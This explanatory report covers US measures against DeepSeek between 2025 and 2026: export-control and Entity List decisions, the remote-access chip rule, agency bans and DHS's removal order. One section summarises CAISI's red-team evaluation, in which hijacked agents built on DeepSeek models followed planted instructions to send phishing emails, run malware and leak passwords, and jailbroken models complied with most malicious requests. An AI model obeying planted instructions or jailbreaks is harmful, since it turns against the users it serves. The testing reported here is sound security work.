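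In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar returned to the military allegation and criticized the technical help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek. Nellis (2026) reported the letter for Reuters in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. Moolenaar acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia provided the help in 2024. Reuters quoted him as writing that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support." His documents show Nvidia's help to DeepSeek but do not show any work by DeepSeek for the military.

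### The Entity List

The Entity List gave the government a standard way to act on these suspicions. It is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that American companies may not supply without a license, which BIS usually refuses. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by Treasury, decides whom to add, and the NSC has no seat on it.

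In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025 but that Commerce had never published the decision. Two people familiar with the matter said more than 100 other companies were in the same position, including CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. One of the two sources said at least 75 were Chinese organizations working on advanced semiconductors, the equipment to make them, or AI models. Others had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. A third source said officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them.

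The sources attributed the delay to relations with Beijing. They said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. In September 2025, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* added 32 organizations, 23 of them in China. But BIS had posted no additions since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Luck compared the list to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles." Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said the gap showed that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

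BIS did not explain to Reuters why it had stopped publishing additions and would not discuss DeepSeek. It said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day against "bad actors." Reuters could not reach DeepSeek outside business hours. Asked about the report, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). He did not address the allegations against DeepSeek in the remarks the newspaper reported.

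Listing DeepSeek would normally have required exporters to get a license to supply it with even ordinary American goods, software and technology, and made approval unlikely. It would not have banned Americans from using DeepSeek's app or models. Sales of advanced chips to China already needed a license, but the lower chance of approval became more important in January 2026, when BIS began to consider H200 sales case by case. Because DeepSeek was not listed, an exporter could apply to supply it without facing an automatic presumption of denial.

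Reuters did not report the committee's reasons or when in 2025 it voted. The approval shows that officials from several departments thought the case against DeepSeek was strong enough to act on, but the report does not connect their decision with the NSC's review.

Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) lists all seven, which are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and do not include DeepSeek. Searches of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no report that Commerce had listed DeepSeek separately, though they did not cover every notice issued since June.

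The Megaspeed case supports what Reuters' sources had said about the administration's motives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board brought him back less than two weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Lutnick's department for failing to list the company sooner. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Trump was speaking about Megaspeed, not DeepSeek, but he publicly gave the same reason the anonymous sources had given in June.

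### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A week before the Megaspeed listing, BIS released a rule on a gap in export controls that the Brookings commentary had pointed out in January 2025. The controls apply when someone ships a chip. A Chinese company that rents computing time from a data center in Malaysia receives no chip, so it could train a model on hardware that nobody could legally send to China. BIS's guidance of May 2026 covered chips going to Chinese-owned companies abroad but did not cover rentals from data centers with other owners.

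Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H200s, that is:

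12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek says it trained V3 would be about 2.7 times the threshold, because an H800 has roughly the same processing score as an H200. BIS counts linked data centers together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators might still stay below the limit.

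The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked Waltz for similar licensing almost two years earlier. BIS also used the rule to formally remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

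The remote access rule is the only chip decision of the period for which an official document credits the NSC. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the NSC. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The press release's wording may have reflected the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick as much as who drafted the rule.

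The press release does not mention DeepSeek or an earlier review. It gives the growth of cloud computing as the reason for the rule. The rule came out during the Megaspeed scandal, when the NSC had different leadership than in January 2025. The NSC could have drawn on earlier work about DeepSeek when it helped write the rule, but its role in November 2026 is not evidence that it did.

The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS is taking public comments until January 19. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the bureau's claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. None of the changes the firm lists affects the January policy on the H200, so as of December 2026 exporters can still seek permission to ship that chip to China, while Blackwells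 remain barred.

Congress may tighten the controls further. Lawmakers from both parties expect to attach several bills to the annual defense legislation, including the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Proposals before the Senate would let Congress review licenses for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track where the chips go, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

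## What US agencies found about DeepSeek's products and where they barred them

Federal and state agencies had to decide whether their employees could use DeepSeek. The Navy had told its personnel not to use it before Leavitt spoke on January 28, 2025, according to CNBC, so the review cannot have caused that ban. By February 11, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia had barred it from state devices. In *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2025), Youngkin called it a threat to his state's citizens. His order also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network, according to *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025). Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills instead.

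Federal agencies acted one at a time. The Commerce Department told staff by email that access to DeepSeek was "broadly prohibited" on government equipment, according to Arpu's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*. A Senate bill, S. 765, would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from every executive agency. The bill covered the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. It arguably would not have covered an American company's product built on DeepSeek's downloadable weights.

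These early bans rested on little more than DeepSeek's own privacy policy and its location in China. Officials published more detailed findings later.

### The Select Committee's report

In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the CCP alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company that the US government had restricted. The committee also found that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed more than 85% of its answers on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, and judged it highly likely that the company had copied American models.

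The 85% figure covers questions on subjects that Beijing censors, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship. The committee had called for tighter controls on DeepSeek before publishing the report. The report's claims about data flows are the easiest to check, because outsiders can monitor where an app sends data.

### What CAISI measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran a more systematic comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version named R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included private tests that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American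 model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

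CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were still fairly low, with V3.1 doing so 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). In a later evaluation of another company's model, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

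Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." The tests support the first claim for the models of that time, but his enthusiasm is a reason to check whether CAISI's later work also favored American models, and not all of it did. In 2025 CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

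DeepSeek reported that V4 was level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 solved 74% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can train toward a public test, deliberately or not, which may partly explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, though the private test may also be harder.

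To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

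GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time. The gap is large for a difficult job, but it might not matter to an office that wants to summarize documents cheaply.

The V4 evaluation included no results for hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company. This is a reason not to assume that every Chinese model shares R1's weaknesses.

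### The app and the weights

Officials' prompts could reach Beijing through DeepSeek's app and hosted service, because Chinese authorities have broad powers to demand data from servers in China. Hosting the models locally removes this risk, as Sheehan pointed out in January 2025, and CAISI ran its 2026 tests on its own cloud servers.

Local hosting does not make the model harder to hijack. If an agency ran R1-0528 on its own machines as an agent that read incoming email, it would still follow an attacker's instructions unusually often. The political slant also remains because it was trained into the weights, although further training can reduce it.

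Jailbreaking is a problem for a business whose customers might misuse its chatbot. But CAISI notes that anyone hosting an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, so a criminal with a private copy of the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 comparison.

### The distillation charge

On January 28, 2025, the day of Leavitt's briefing, David Sacks also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. He said on Fox News that there was substantial evidence of this, and OpenAI said that week that it had seen some evidence. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

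When *Nature* published their R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers responded that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A model trained on such pages could come to resemble OpenAI's models in some ways without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

The American companies made more specific allegations in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models and that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed just over 150,000 of those exchanges, about 1%, to DeepSeek. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, and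 outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind their claims.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, endorsed the charge in joint advisory AA26-251A. They wrote that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had taken "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the advisory.

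Three security agencies are a stronger source than two competitors, though the agencies may have relied partly on the competitors' records. Their total does not show how much DeepSeek gained. Even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of V3's training text. But developers use far less text to teach a finished model to reason, so a few billion tokens of good examples could matter a great deal at that stage.

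Chan (2026) noted in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that Beijing dismissed the claims. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks with the Americans that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard, but that does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

Distillation also has little bearing on whether an agency can safely use DeepSeek, because training a model on stolen outputs does not determine whether it is secure or protects what its users type.

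### Homeland Security's order

A December 2025 law passed by Congress restricted DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Civilian agencies could still set their own rules until the Department of Homeland Security issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01.

Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to judge whether a supplier endangers national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the process. The council can take referrals from inside or outside the government. It reviews public and nonpublic information and recommends whether to exclude the supplier from government purchasing, remove its products, or both. Homeland Security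 then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The government first used this power in 2025.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order after the council recommended it. The printed order is dated July 24, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and the Associated Press also dated it to late July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gave June 26, which is probably a mistake. The public learned of the order on October 19, and the Federal Register published it the next day. Officials have not explained the delay of almost three months.

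Mullin instructed civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online government marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems immediately or ask for an exception. Neither instruction applies to national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence.

An agency has 60 days from "the issuance of this Order" to request an exception in writing. It must give a "compelling justification," such as harm to an essential function, and describe any other protections it could use. CISA approves or rejects the request. It is unclear from the notice whether the 60 days run from July 24, which would make the deadline September 22, or from publication on October 20, which would make it December 19. The September deadline would cause little trouble if agencies received the order in July, but a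 contractor that first read it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to apply.

Mullin "encouraged" but did not require agencies to monitor their traffic, keep better logs and flag unusual activity until they finish removing the products.

Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out. The governing regulation, published in the eCFR, does not require organizations outside the federal government to remove anything unless they are federal contractors or subcontractors covered by an order.

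Neither Bot Mutiny's detailed account nor Johnson's credits the NSC. Mullin cited the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence." The 2018 act gives seats on the council to the White House budget office and several departments and agencies, but not to the NSC. NSC staff could have referred DeepSeek to the council or supplied some of the unpublished evidence, but no public document shows this. The order resembles the purchasing ban that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked Waltz to consider in January 2025, although they wanted the ban to cover every AI system based on a Chinese model.

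### The evidence and the problem of hidden products

Most of the risks Mullin described come from DeepSeek's hosted service. He wrote that it collects personal information from people who open accounts, may "digitally fingerprint" them, and could send what officials type to China, where it "could produce actionable intelligence." Bot Mutiny names three of the sources in the footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report, and an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure. In February 2025, NowSecure had found that the app sent some data unencrypted and used an outdated form of encryption for the rest.

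This is good evidence against letting officials use the app, but weaker support for the order's widest provision, which covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." Mullin relied on the statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" to justify covering products that run entirely on American servers. The malware concern is speculative, since a model is a file of numbers and thousands of outside researchers have downloaded it. CAISI's hijacking results would have made a stronger argument, but they are not among the three sources Bot Mutiny names. The distillation advisory could not have been a source, because the agencies released it six weeks after the order's date.

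Johnson observed that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could also apply to American models. Johnson also noted that the order names no other Chinese developer, although the government had accused several others of distillation. An agency that removes DeepSeek may therefore legally replace it with a model from Moonshot or Alibaba, which are subject to the same Chinese laws on access to data.

Agencies may also struggle to find everything they are supposed to remove. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identified third-party products as a major tracking challenge. Downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, by CAISI's count, and anyone who downloads a model can modify and rename it. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship and released it as R1 1776. A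 vendor could build a document search tool on such a model and sell it to an agency whose buyers never see DeepSeek's name. It is less clear whether "developed using" also covers software that an engineer wrote with DeepSeek's help, or a different model trained on its outputs. A broad reading would cover products that no inspection could identify, so agencies would have to depend on what vendors told them.

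### Beijing's response

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). Mao did not discuss the servers in China or the law that gives the authorities access to them.

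The Commerce Ministry responded more sharply. In Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), its spokesperson called the order discriminatory and said it disregarded understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests. The order may not have met that standard for retaliation, since DeepSeek's models are mostly free and many federal employees had been barred from using them since early 2025.
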